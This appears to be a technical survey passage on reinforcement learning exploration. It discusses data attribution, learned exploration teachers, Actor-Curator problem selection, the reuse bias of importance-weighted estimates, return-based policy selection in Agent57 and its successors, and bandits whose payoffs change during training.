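Working out how a trained model would have differed without a particular piece of its training data is a research problem of its own, called data attribution. The direct method is to leave out one piece at a time and retrain. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that stores one new experience per update. After a million updates, there are about a million experiences to leave out, and each requires another million updates, or about a trillion in total. For a simulated humanoid robot, Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that the direct method would take more than 460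 days, compared with about one day for their shortcut. The shortcut trains a random half of the network on each experience, and later estimates that experience's influence by running the agent on the half that wasn't trained on it.

Both methods keep the rest of the data fixed, but an agent that had not learned from an experience would have acted differently afterwards and collected different data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the first study of data attribution for agents that learn while they act, avoids this problem by looking at a single round of PPO, in which the data are fixed. It scores each recorded step by whether it moves the parameters in a direction that should improve the policy. Even within one round, raw returns were too noisy to serve as the target, so the study used a smoother estimate instead. The most harmful steps tended to be those where the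 agent had badly misjudged how good its action was.

A score that covers only one round can be wrong about a step's long-term effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended the method over several rounds and found steps in a simulated moon landing that looked harmful at first but helped the agent later. They also tested their scores by removing groups of steps, training again for two rounds with fresh data, and checking whether the scores had predicted the effect. The rank correlation was only 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on another, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Even with these weak correlations, dropping the steps with the worst scores reduced the data PPO needed to reach the same performance by 43% on average across six tasks. Choosing among 60 modulations is probably harder than finding the worst steps, because it requires a reliable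 ranking of the good ones.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that in some learning problems, no amount of replaying recorded data can show what an experience contributed. Replaying can even give the contribution the wrong sign. In one example, a learner chooses twice between two arms. If the second choice is fixed as recorded, learning more from the first result appears to make the final policy worse. But if the learner is free to change the second choice, learning more from the first result makes the final policy better, because that result steers the learner towards the better arm.

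Rege also finds two exceptions. If the learning rate is small and the policy keeps some randomness, the error from replaying shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The effect can also be recovered if the learner influences its future data only through its actions, as in an ordinary game or simulator. An algorithm can then reweight the recorded episodes by how likely the changed agent would have been to produce them. This works only if the original agent had some chance of doing everything the changed agent might do, and a greedy behaviour policy gives most of those actions zero probability.

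## Methods that estimate the improvement anyway

Noisy estimates can still be useful if an algorithm averages enough of them. Policy-gradient methods change a policy slightly after each reward, so no single reward has to be accurate. *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applies this to exploration by training one policy to explore and using the improvement of another policy as its reward.

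### A teacher that explores for a student

The student uses DDPG, a method for tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. DDPG learns from a replay memory, and its evaluation policy takes one definite action in each state. It usually explores by adding random noise to that action. Xu and colleagues instead let a teacher, a separate neural network, collect the exploratory data. One cycle runs as follows:

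1. The teacher acts in the environment, typically for 100 steps, which gives a data set D₀.
2. A trial version of the student trains on D₀ alone.
3. The trial version acts, typically for 200 steps, which gives a second data set D₁ and an estimate of its return.
4. The teacher's reward is this return minus the estimated return of the student before the trial.
5. The teacher's actions in D₀ become more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.
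6. Both data sets go into the replay memory, and the actual student trains on samples from the whole memory.

The fifth step is an ordinary policy-gradient update of the teacher's parameters φ, with learning rate η:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\left(\hat R_{\pi'} - \hat R_{\pi}\right)\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

π is the student, π′ is its trial version and π_φ is the teacher. The term in brackets is an estimate of learning progress, with the teacher's data in place of an episode under a modulation. It measures the effect of the trial update on D₀, which may differ from the effect of the student's real update on the whole memory. All the teacher's actions in a cycle also share one reward, so useless actions get as much credit as useful ones.

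Each estimate is very rough. In Pendulum, 200 steps make one episode. For tasks with longer episodes, such as the running robot HalfCheetah, each cycle used 1,000 exploration steps and 2,000 evaluation steps, or two full evaluation episodes. By the earlier sample-size arithmetic, only enormous gains can be detected from so few episodes. HalfCheetah training took about 1.5 million steps, which allows roughly 500 cycles for the noise to average out. But the student keeps changing, so early rewards may be a poor guide to what would help it later.

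The method still did better than standard DDPG on five of six tasks, with three runs per task:

| Task | Learned exploration | Standard DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 7718 | 2795 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 745 | 499 |
| Hopper | 205 | 135 |
| Pendulum | −123 | −206 |
| HalfCheetah | 2011 | 1594 |
| Reacher | −12.16 | −11.67 |

On Inverted Double Pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles on a cart, it matched the best DDPG result after about a sixth of the training steps. It brought no gain on Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. The baseline was weak by later standards. In *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022), the newer algorithms SAC and TD3 scored more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah and a perfect 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum.

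It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the improvement signal. Xu and colleagues found that an independent teacher did better than one that copied the student and only learned how much noise to add. Their maps of visited states show the independent teacher exploring regions that the student rarely entered, but this was already true in the first 50 episodes, when the teacher was still close to random. A second, very different policy may therefore help even without training. The experiments did not include a teacher with the same budget and a meaningless reward, which would have tested this.

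The method spends two of every three environment steps on evaluating the student. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the method more sample-efficient, because the evaluation steps go into the replay memory and the student learns from them. This argument works for DDPG, but not for an algorithm such as PPO that discards old data. The student also acts without exploratory noise during evaluation, so only a third of the new data are exploratory. In the 23-by-23 room, most evaluation episodes would repeat a route that the agent already knew.

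### Other ways to compare returns

The teacher's reward covers only the next update, so it would fail on the building with three locked doors. *Learning Efficient and Effective Exploration Policies with Counterfactual Meta Policy* (Yang, Ye and Liu, 2019) kept the same reward but trained a second network to predict the discounted sum of future improvements. It also compared the teacher's actions with those the student would have taken in the same states. The teacher's score is the difference in predicted improvement plus β times the difference in ordinary action values, so a larger β keeps the teacher closer to actions that earn reward now.

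On HalfCheetah, the full method reached a return of 1,500 after about 0.4 million steps, while a version without the comparison needed about 1.5 million. Gains were harder to get on Hopper and on tasks where exploration was not the main difficulty. The training target also amplifies errors in the prediction of future improvements. If Q is this prediction and r is the latest improvement, the target for the next prediction is (Q − r)/γ. This multiplies any error in Q by 1/γ, whereas the target in ordinary Q-learning multiplies it by γ.

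The difference in return can also train a policy for choosing old data. Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Experience Replay Optimization*, trained a network to select which stored steps a DDPG agent should learn from. The network's reward is the change in the average return over the last 100 episodes, so it needs no extra evaluation episodes. If R_k is the return of episode k, most of this change cancels:

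$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=k-99}^{k} R_i - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=k-100}^{k-1} R_i = \frac{R_k - R_{k-100}}{100}$$

The latest selection thus gets credit for the difference between the current episode and one from 100 episodes ago, although 99 other selections were made in between. Even so, the method learned faster or reached higher returns than uniform replay on most of eight control tasks, with five runs each. On HalfCheetah, the network came to prefer steps with low TD errors, the opposite of what prioritised replay does.

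Population-based training avoids the problem of credit by training several learners separately. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained a population of models in parallel, each with its own settings. The algorithm periodically copies the parameters of the best performers and changes their settings slightly (summarised in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019). Two copies with the same parameters start with the same return, so any later difference in their returns is a difference in learning progress. If the settings include an exploration rate, the algorithm can find a schedule for it. However, 20 learners that each collect their own data use 20 times as much experience as one, and frequent comparisons favour settings that raise returns quickly.

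*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement directly, despite the compute this requires. It starts with mathematics problems that a small language model failed in all of 128 attempts. A teacher copy of the model writes sets of 64 practice questions, and student copies train on each set for ten updates. The teacher's reward is the gain in student accuracy on 64 of the hard problems, averaged over several students to reduce noise. After each set, the students return to their starting parameters.

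The teacher never sees the hard problems, but its questions still helped. Given 32 attempts per problem, models trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of the held-out hard problems from one benchmark. Adding the teacher's best questions to the training raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while training only on hard problems with four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points. When Sundaram and colleagues instead rewarded teachers for questions of moderate difficulty, one teacher in three produced questions from which students learned little or nothing. They say the method's main limitation is the computation needed to train so many students.

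### Estimating the gain from old answers

It is also possible to estimate an improvement without running the new policy at all. Take a language model π that answers a problem x with a single text y and receives a reward R(y | x). The expected return J(π) is the average reward over problems and answers. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the old model's average reward on the same problem:

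$$A_\pi(y \mid x) = R(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[R(y' \mid x)\right]$$

Now let π′ be the model after an update. Averaging the old model's advantages over the new model's answers gives the new average reward minus the old one, which is exactly the improvement:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[A_\pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the performance-difference identity for single answers. It still requires answers from the new model, but a change of weights removes that requirement. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old probability π(y | x) turns an average over new answers into a weighted average over old ones:

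$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,A_\pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction is called an importance weight, and it makes an answer count for more if the update has made that answer more likely. As with Rege's reweighted episodes, the old model must be able to give any answer the new one might give.

Suppose a problem has one right answer with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. An update raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, so the true improvement is 0.1.

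| Answer | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Advantage | Weight × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.875 | −0.2 | −0.175 |

Averaging the last column with the old probabilities gives 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.1, which is the correct value. An estimate from a small sample is less exact. With eight old answers, it is 0.17 if two are right and −0.175 if none are.

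### Actor-Curator

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, use this formula to choose training problems for a language model. The actor is the language model, and the curator is a smaller network that chooses its problems. In each round, the algorithm draws 2,048 candidates from a bank of up to 30,000 problems, and the curator picks 256. The actor writes eight answers to each and trains on them. One forward pass of the updated actor over those answers then gives their new probabilities, the only missing input to the importance weights.

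The algorithm averages weight times advantage over the eight answers and multiplies by the problem's share of the evaluation set. It also divides by the probability of choosing the problem, so that rarely chosen problems are not undervalued. The result is the estimated utility Û of problem x in round t. In the simplest version, the curator is a table of probabilities that changes by

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{\eta \hat U_t(x)}$$

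where η controls the size of the change. Problems with high estimated gains become more likely, while a minimum probability keeps the others in play. Since the bank is too large for a table, the curator network learns an approximation of this rule, with limits on how far each update can go.

Gu and colleagues also prove a regret bound. Regret is the total shortfall compared with choosing the best available problem in every round, leaving aside the cost of the minimum probability. Over T rounds it grows no faster than

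$$T^{2/3}\,V_T^{1/3}$$

where V_T adds up the largest change in any problem's utility from each round to the next. If utilities change slowly, the average shortfall per round becomes small. If the largest change stays the same size in every round, V_T grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, which then no longer promises that the curator will catch up. The proof covers an idealised table that starts afresh at regular intervals rather than the curator network, and it assumes unbiased estimates of utility.

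The main experiments trained a model with three billion parameters and compared peak scores within the first 100 training steps. On ARC-1D, a set of puzzles about finding patterns in rows of symbols, Actor-Curator scored 36.4%, compared with 27.9% for the best alternative. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, it scored 30.0% against 23.3%, a relative gain of 29% that amounts to solving nine problems instead of seven. Choosing problems at random did better than Actor-Curator on the MATH500 benchmark, with 83% against 81%. With a second model, Actor-Curator's advantage shrank to 0.75 percentage points on ARC-1D and one problem on AIME.

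Gu and colleagues estimate that measuring the gain this way adds only about 9% to training time, although their detailed measurements range from 9% to 19%. The curator did worse when they replaced the estimated improvement with the average size of the advantages, and when they trained it to predict utilities instead of using the bandit update. These ablations suggest that both parts help, but they compare final performance, so they do not show how closely the estimates match the true gains.

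### Scoring a model on its own training data

Using the same eight answers to train the actor and to estimate its improvement is a problem because the importance-weighted formula is exact for a fixed new model, but here the new model depends on which answers came up. Gu and colleagues give a proof that their estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The proof assumes the answers are independent samples and holds the updated model fixed while averaging over them, so it ignores that the model has just trained on those answers.

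In the two-answer problem, suppose the old model again has a 0.2 chance of being right, but samples only one answer and trains on it. A right answer raises the chance to 0.36, while a wrong one raises it to 0.21. (In a model with a single parameter, a small policy-gradient step makes the first change 16 times as large as the second.) The true average gain is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimate is 1.44 after a right answer and about −0.20 after a wrong one, which averages 0.13. This is more than three times the true gain because the same right answer that causes the large update is also used to estimate its benefit.

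The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Let g be the gradient calculated from a batch of answers, and let the model take a small step αg. Judged by the same batch, the step gains α|g|² on average. Its true gain is α times the product of g with the true gradient, which is the average of g. The two averages differ by

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}|g|^2 - \alpha\left|\mathbb{E}\,g\right|^2 = \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

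so the estimate treats noise in the gradient as if it were improvement. Ying and colleagues call this the reuse bias. They prove that after one sufficiently small gradient step, the estimated return is on average strictly too high unless every possible batch gives the same gradient.

They also measured the bias in small grid worlds, where they could compare estimated and true returns. With 30 stored trajectories, the overestimate was 0.57 times the true return on a 5-by-5 grid, twice the true return on an 8-by-8 grid and 19 times on a 16-by-16 grid. With 50 trajectories, the overestimate on the largest grid was still 13 times the true return. These policies were trained to maximise the estimate itself, so a single cautious update of a language model should bias the estimate much less.

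Sampling more answers per problem also helps. In the two-answer example, eight answers reduce the overestimate to about 28%. But the bias is larger for harder problems. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the estimate with eight answers is still almost seven times the true gain. The estimates still rank two-answer problems correctly, but they exaggerate the value of the hard ones relative to the rest. A real model has billions of parameters, so its gradient can be noisy in many more directions.

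Random grading errors are worse because they can create a false gain. Suppose two equally good answers each have a probability of 0.5, and a faulty grader gives 1 to one and 0 to the other by chance. If the update raises the probability of the answer graded 1 to 0.6, the estimate is (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5)/2 = 0.1, although the model has not improved. The curator would then learn to choose problems with unreliable grading. Gu and colleagues recommend their method for tasks with objectively checkable answers, where this risk is lower.

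They also observe that the actor's gradients are larger under the curator than with random problems, which they take as a sign of more informative training. But large gradients raise the estimate whether they contain signal or noise, so their size alone does not show that training is more informative. A simple remedy would be to train on four of the eight answers and calculate the improvement from the other four, though this would leave less training data per problem. Ying and colleagues instead penalise policies for changing the probabilities of stored trajectories too much. On the 16-by-16 grid with 30 trajectories, this reduced the overestimate from 19 times the true return to 0.43 times.

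### Gains on other problems and long episodes

Actor-Curator gives each problem credit for the model's improvement on that same problem. Suppose training on problem A raises the success rate on A by 10 percentage points and changes nothing else, while training on problem B raises the success rate on B by 2 points and on 50 other problems by 1 point each. The total improvement from B is about five times as large, but A gets more credit. If some of the other 50 problems are in the same batch, they get credit for the improvement that came from training on B.

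Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their division of credit is exact only if each problem has its own separate parameters, but argue that it remains a good first-order approximation for small updates. Small updates do not remove the error, though, because halving the step halves the effect of training on a problem both for that problem and for others. Training is also meant to improve performance on other problems. The AIME problems were not in the training bank, so the whole gain on AIME carried over from training on other problems. The practice-question method of Sundaram and colleagues does capture such gains, because it tests students on problems other than those they practised.

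Long answers make the weights unstable. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text a model generates, so small changes multiply. The actor's training objective stops raising an answer's probability once the average probability per token has risen by 0.04%. Over 4,096 tokens, the longest answer allowed, even that rise gives a weight of about 5. A few long answers can therefore dominate an average over eight answers.

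The same thing happens in games and robot tasks. For an episode with many actions, the advantage of each action is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding these up along an episode cancels all the values in between:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[R_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\right] = G_0 - V^\pi(s_0)$$

The right-hand side again equals the improvement when averaged over the new policy's episodes. But reweighting an old episode now means multiplying the weights of all its actions. If each weight is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, the product has a variance of 1.7 after 100 actions and about 21,000 after 1,000. Ying and colleagues note that this exponential growth is well known and has led to many methods for reducing the variance.

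Actor-Curator chooses problems, not exploratory behaviours. All its answers come from the actor at one temperature, so the old and new models are never far apart. To choose among modulations, it would have to use episodes of much more random behaviour to estimate how much a greedy evaluation policy had improved. Such an episode has zero weight unless every action in it matches the new greedy policy. An Atari episode of 10,000 frames has 2,500 decisions, so even if only 1% of actions were random, only about one episode in 80 billion would contain no random actions.

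## Episodic return as a substitute

An agent learns its score at the end of every episode at no extra cost. After some initial experiments, Schaul and colleagues used this score as their proxy for learning progress on Atari. They rate a modulation z by its episodic return, the undiscounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode under z:

$$f_t(z) = \sum_i R_i$$

Using episodic return requires no copy of the agent, no evaluation episodes and no importance weights. They say that the best choice of proxy has to be determined by experiment and that their paper "only scratches the surface".

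### Why return might track progress

Learning progress is the evaluation policy's return after learning minus its return before. The return before learning is the same for every modulation, so ranking modulations by learning progress gives the same order as ranking them by the evaluation policy's return after learning. Episodic return instead ranks them by the behaviour policy's return before learning.

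Schaul and colleagues give two reasons why episodic return might still predict learning progress. The first is that an agent tends to have good episodes before it has learned a good policy. In the 23-by-23 room, using return as the signal gives immediate credit to the modulation that first finds the far corner. Comparing the evaluation policy before and after each episode would instead give credit to whichever modulation was in use when the value estimates finally propagated back to the start.

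The second reason is replay. An episode's return doesn't depend on how much the agent already knows about the episode. However, their agent replays stored steps with large TD errors more often, so its training still depends on what it gets wrong. This helps only if the useful steps are in memory, because replay can't draw on episodes that no behaviour policy has produced.

They also prefer absolute returns to gains. If an agent improves by one point per episode, its gain is always 1, so an algorithm that tracks gains has no reason to retry other modulations, even though the agent has changed a lot. A rising return does give it a reason to retry them. But leaving out the evaluation policy's current return preserves the ranking of modulations only if all the scores come from the same moment. In this example, a modulation last tried 100 episodes ago looks 100 points worse than an equally good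 one tried just now.

### A greedy arm and an exploratory arm

Suppose a bandit chooses between two arms. The greedy arm always earns 100, and the agent learns nothing from it. The exploratory arm usually earns 80, but in one episode out of 50 it finds a route worth 300, which the agent then adopts.

| | Greedy arm | Exploratory arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 100 | 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 300 = 84.4 |
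| Learning progress per episode | 0 | 0.02 × (300 − 100) = 4 |

Ranking the arms by mean return puts them in the wrong order. The exploratory arm would overtake the greedy arm in mean return only if it found the route in more than one in 11 episodes, and by then its learning progress would be about 18 points per episode.

A bandit that always picks the arm with the higher mean would leave the agent at a return of 100 forever. If it picked an arm at random in half of the episodes, the exploratory arm would get a quarter of them, and the agent would find the route after 200 episodes on average instead of 50. Once the learner had adopted the new route, the greedy arm would benefit, earning 300 per episode although it had no part in the discovery.

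### Luck, missing rewards and safe arms

The ranking is wrong because episodic return measures how well the agent acts while exploring. Random actions lower the behaviour policy's return, but the evaluation policy does not take them. Episodic return is also undiscounted, so it is no higher for a modulation that finds shortcuts through the room.

Return also depends on luck. Suppose half the episodes start next to the reward, where every arm scores 1, and the other half start so far away that every arm scores 0. After four episodes per arm, on average one arm in 16 will have scored 1 every time and another one in 16 will have scored 0 every time, although all the arms are equally good. Averaging over more episodes reduces this error, but the agent keeps changing while those episodes are collected.

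Without rewards, every arm has the same score, as in the first LavaWorld experiment. The agent may still be learning something useful, such as which moves are deadly or the code for the first of three locked doors.

Where mistakes lose points, ranking arms by return favours those that avoid risk. An arm that stays away from a dangerous area can outscore one that enters it and sometimes dies, even if the only large reward is on the other side. The greedy arm in the example above is similarly safe, because its score never falls below 100.

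### Agent57

The best-known agent that chooses exploration by return is Agent57. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, present it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It learns a family of 32 policies, each of which maximises a different mix of rewards:

$$r_j = r^e + \beta_j\, r^i$$

Here r^e is the reward from the game, r^i is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the weight β_j ranges from 0 to 0.3. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the agent looks ahead between about 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the policy. Agent57 learns different action values for each policy, whereas the modulations of Schaul and colleagues all use one set.

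Before each episode, a bandit called the meta-controller picks one of the 32 policies. The bandit's reward is the undiscounted game score without the novelty bonus, so a policy that seeks novelty gets credit only for the points it earns. The agent runs as 256 parallel copies, called actors. Each actor has its own bandit because the actors take random actions at different fixed rates, and an actor's rate may affect which policy scores best.

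An actor's bandit uses only its last 160 episodes, or five for each of the 32 policies if it spreads them evenly. If all the policies were equally good and returns had a standard deviation of 100, the highest of the 32 averages would be about 90 points too high. But the actors pick a policy at random half the time, so they keep trying the others even when one policy has been lucky.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the controller separately by adding it to R2D2, which has no novelty bonus. They first gave R2D2 Retrace, the learning rule that Agent57 uses. The scores below are on a scale where random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%.

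| | Original R2D2 | R2D2 with Retrace | With Retrace and controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 1,936% | 1,458% | 2,358% |
| Mean score | 4,622% | 3,518% | 5,462% |
| Games above human level | 52 | 52 | 54 |

On the ten hardest games, the controller raised the average by nearly 20 percentage points, with each game capped at 100%. These gains are large, but just over half of the increase in the median only recovers what R2D2 lost by switching to Retrace.

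The version of R2D2 with the controller also had other changes. It trains a family of policies with different discount factors, while ordinary R2D2 uses only one. The discount factor matters a great deal in Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end of a run. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9999, R2D2 came close to the human score on Skiing, but the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of games.

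The controller also uses returns to pick the policy for evaluation. Return is the right measure there, because the goal of evaluation is a high score, not instructive data. Since this choice can also raise the score, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better exploration.

Another comparison suggests that exploration may have mattered less than the discount factor. Agent57 builds on Never Give Up (NGU), an agent that chooses uniformly among its policies. On the ten hardest games, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared an improved NGU with a version that also had the controller and could use higher discount factors. With these additions, the score on Skiing rose from −19,818 to −4,279, just above the human score of −4,337.

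On three other games, the average score fell:

| Game | Without controller | With controller | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,540 | 7,967 | 4,753 |
| Solaris | 44,771 | 17,254 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 3,249 | 2,577 | 1,188 |

Scores on all three games stayed above human level, so an average that caps each game at 100% of human level doesn't include these losses. That average, calculated from the published scores, rose by about 11 points, 10 of them from Skiing. Results varied widely between runs, so the fall on any one game may be due to chance.

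R2D2 with the controller had a higher median score than Agent57's 1,933%, but it stayed below human level on three games that are hard to explore.

| Game | Human | R2D2 with controller | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 79,716 |

In such games an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first positive reward. A controller that selects policies by return can favour one that finds rewards only after some policy has found them. In Agent57, the novelty bonus produces policies that keep exploring. The zero on Pitfall! may also result from the agent avoiding penalties. Random play scores −229, so an agent can beat it just by not losing points.

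However, return sometimes favours more exploratory policies. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, exploratory policies with low discount factors had the highest returns early in training. Later, policies with less exploration and longer horizons did best. The agent found this desirable schedule using only game scores.

### MEME and β-DQN

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on every game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 390 million with a successor called MEME. MEME has 16 policies and still uses the game score to choose among them. It passed the human benchmark on 54 games within 200 million frames, the same number Schaul and colleagues used to train their agents.

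There is little reason to credit the controller for this speed-up. Kapturowski and colleagues changed the learning rule, the network and the way the agent uses stored data. In their main ablations, they remove these changes one at a time but always keep the controller. They also report that the bandit's settings "did not seem to be very important".

They suspect this is because MEME trains all 16 policies on every episode, so it may matter less which policy collected the data. Half of the training loss comes from the policy that played the episode, and the other half is the average loss over all 16 policies. They did not test this explanation thoroughly.

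*β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines return with a direct reward for exploring. Its agent extends DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. A second network estimates from the replay memory how often the agent has taken each action in each state. The agent uses these estimates to build 13 policies. Two try rarely taken actions, one keeps to familiar actions with high values, and the other ten differ in how much they rely on high values for unfamiliar actions, which may be overestimates.

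The controller picks the policy with the highest sum of two averages over the last 1,000 episodes:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \text{mean return of } \pi + \text{mean share of exploratory actions under } \pi$$

An action is exploratory if it differs from the one the familiar, high-value policy would have taken. Suppose one policy stays away from a cliff and always scores 0, while another falls off in a fifth of its episodes, for a mean return of −0.2. The first policy ranks higher on return alone. If 30% of the second policy's actions are exploratory and none of the first's are, adding this fraction to the return gives the second policy 0.1 and the first 0, so the second ranks higher.

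But the bonus cannot exceed 1, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. It determines the choice when all returns are equal, as they often are before the first success. In the two-arm example, it would raise the exploratory arm from 84.4 to at most 85.4, still far below 100.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on MiniGrid, a set of small mazes with rare rewards, and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with frequent rewards. They ran it ten times on each task, for five million steps each time. They compared it with RND, which adds a novelty bonus to the reward.

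| | DQN | RND | β-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, average success rate | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Hardest lava maze, success rate | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| MinAtar, average return | 36.44 | 22.79 | 52.44 |
| Computational cost | 100% | 153% | 139% |

β-DQN matched the novelty bonus on the mazes and did much better on the games. It was weaker on the hardest lava maze, where rewards are rare and exploring is deadly, so return is least useful there. The random repeats of Dabney and colleagues reached a success rate of only 0.21 on MiniGrid, because the agent kept running into obstacles.

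MiniGrid also generates a new map for every episode, so a high return may only mean that the map was easy. In trials on one maze and one game, the agent performed worse when the controller used only the last 100 episodes (about eight per policy) than when it used 500 or more. One would expect this if luck dominates short averages. The two main ablations changed the number of policies and the way the agent learns its values, so they don't show what return or the bonus contributed.

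### Reward signals for choosing temperatures and modes

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a related signal for language models in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*. They want to choose the sampling temperature that leads to the best model after training. This goal is close to learning progress, but they say optimising it directly is impractical, so they instead compare the rewards of answers the model has already written.

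For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers at one temperature. The advantage A_i of answer i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method then calculates how likely each answer would have been at every candidate temperature T_k. It scales these likelihoods into weights w that add up to 1 for each answer, and rates each temperature by

$$\text{score}(T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k(i)\,A_i$$

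where N is the number of answers in the batch. A temperature gains if it makes good answers more likely and loses if it makes bad ones more likely. The method smooths the scores over time and then turns them into probabilities for choosing the next temperature.

This is better in two ways than an ordinary bandit that uses episodic return. Each answer provides information about all the temperatures, not just the one that produced it. Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes the effect of differences in prompt difficulty, which correspond to lucky starts in a game. Rare successes also count heavily. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong one. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method did better than fixed temperatures and hand-written schedules.

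Episodic return measures the quality of the model's current answers rather than what the model learns from them. When a prompt is too hard for the model and every answer is wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the returns give no guidance on how to explore.

Other methods replace the average with a different summary of the rewards. *MM-LMPC* (2026), a method for controllers that repeat a task, rates each mode of operation by the lowest cost it has achieved, with a bonus for rarely tried modes. In the two-arm example, scoring each arm by its best return would put the exploratory arm ahead as soon as it found the route, which would happen within 50 tries about 64% of the time. However, in a noisy environment, one lucky episode would keep an arm's score high indefinitely.

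*Spotlight* (2026), a system for training diffusion models, uses a bandit to find exploration settings that maximise the variance of rewards. Maximising variance would also pick the exploratory arm here, since its returns have a standard deviation of about 31, compared with zero for the greedy arm. But high variance can come from irreducible noise as well as from rare discoveries, so an arm with purely random rewards could score higher than either of these arms.

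## Bandit algorithms for a signal that changes during training

A bandit that chooses modulations gets one noisy payoff per episode. Averaging over many episodes reduces the noise, but the agent keeps learning, so older payoffs come from an earlier version of the agent. The bandit therefore has to give older payoffs less weight, and the main design question is how quickly that weight should fall.

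### Why ordinary bandits fail

The best-known bandit algorithm is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. At its k-th choice it picks the arm a with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu(a) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{N(a)}}$$

where μ̂(a) is the average of all the arm's payoffs so far, N(a) is the number of times UCB has picked it, and β sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for arms with little data. Thompson sampling, the other common choice, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. In their standard forms, both assume that an arm's average payoff never changes.

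Suppose that arm A gives a reward of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 60 in each one after that, while arm B always gives 80. A's overall average takes another 1,000 episodes to fall to 80. If we ignore the bonus, UCB keeps picking A during those episodes, even though B is now better.

Most bandit algorithms for changing payoffs assume that the changes don't depend on which arm the algorithm picks. Here, every modulation trains the same network, so every choice can change the payoff of every arm. When the exploratory arm from the earlier example finds the route worth 300, the greedy arm's payoff rises from 100 to 300.

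*Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection* (Laroche and Féraud, 2017) defines two kinds of regret. Short-sighted regret compares each choice with the best choice for the learners as they are at that moment. Absolute regret compares it with the best policy that any of the learners could ever reach. In the two-arm example, a bandit that always picks the greedy arm has no short-sighted regret, but its absolute regret is 200 per episode. So a bandit can track changing payoffs perfectly and still leave the agent stuck.

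### Noise and lag

Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of σ, and that one arm's expected return rises by δ per episode relative to the others. If the bandit plays this arm in every episode and averages the last n returns, the noise in the average is σ/√n. The returns are about n/2 episodes old on average, so the average also lags behind the current value by about nδ/2. The expected squared error is

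$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n^2\delta^2}{4}$$

which is smallest at

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With a noise of 100 and a drift of 1 per episode, the best window is about 27 episodes.

| Window (episodes) | Noise | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7 | 2.5 | 44.8 |
| 27 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

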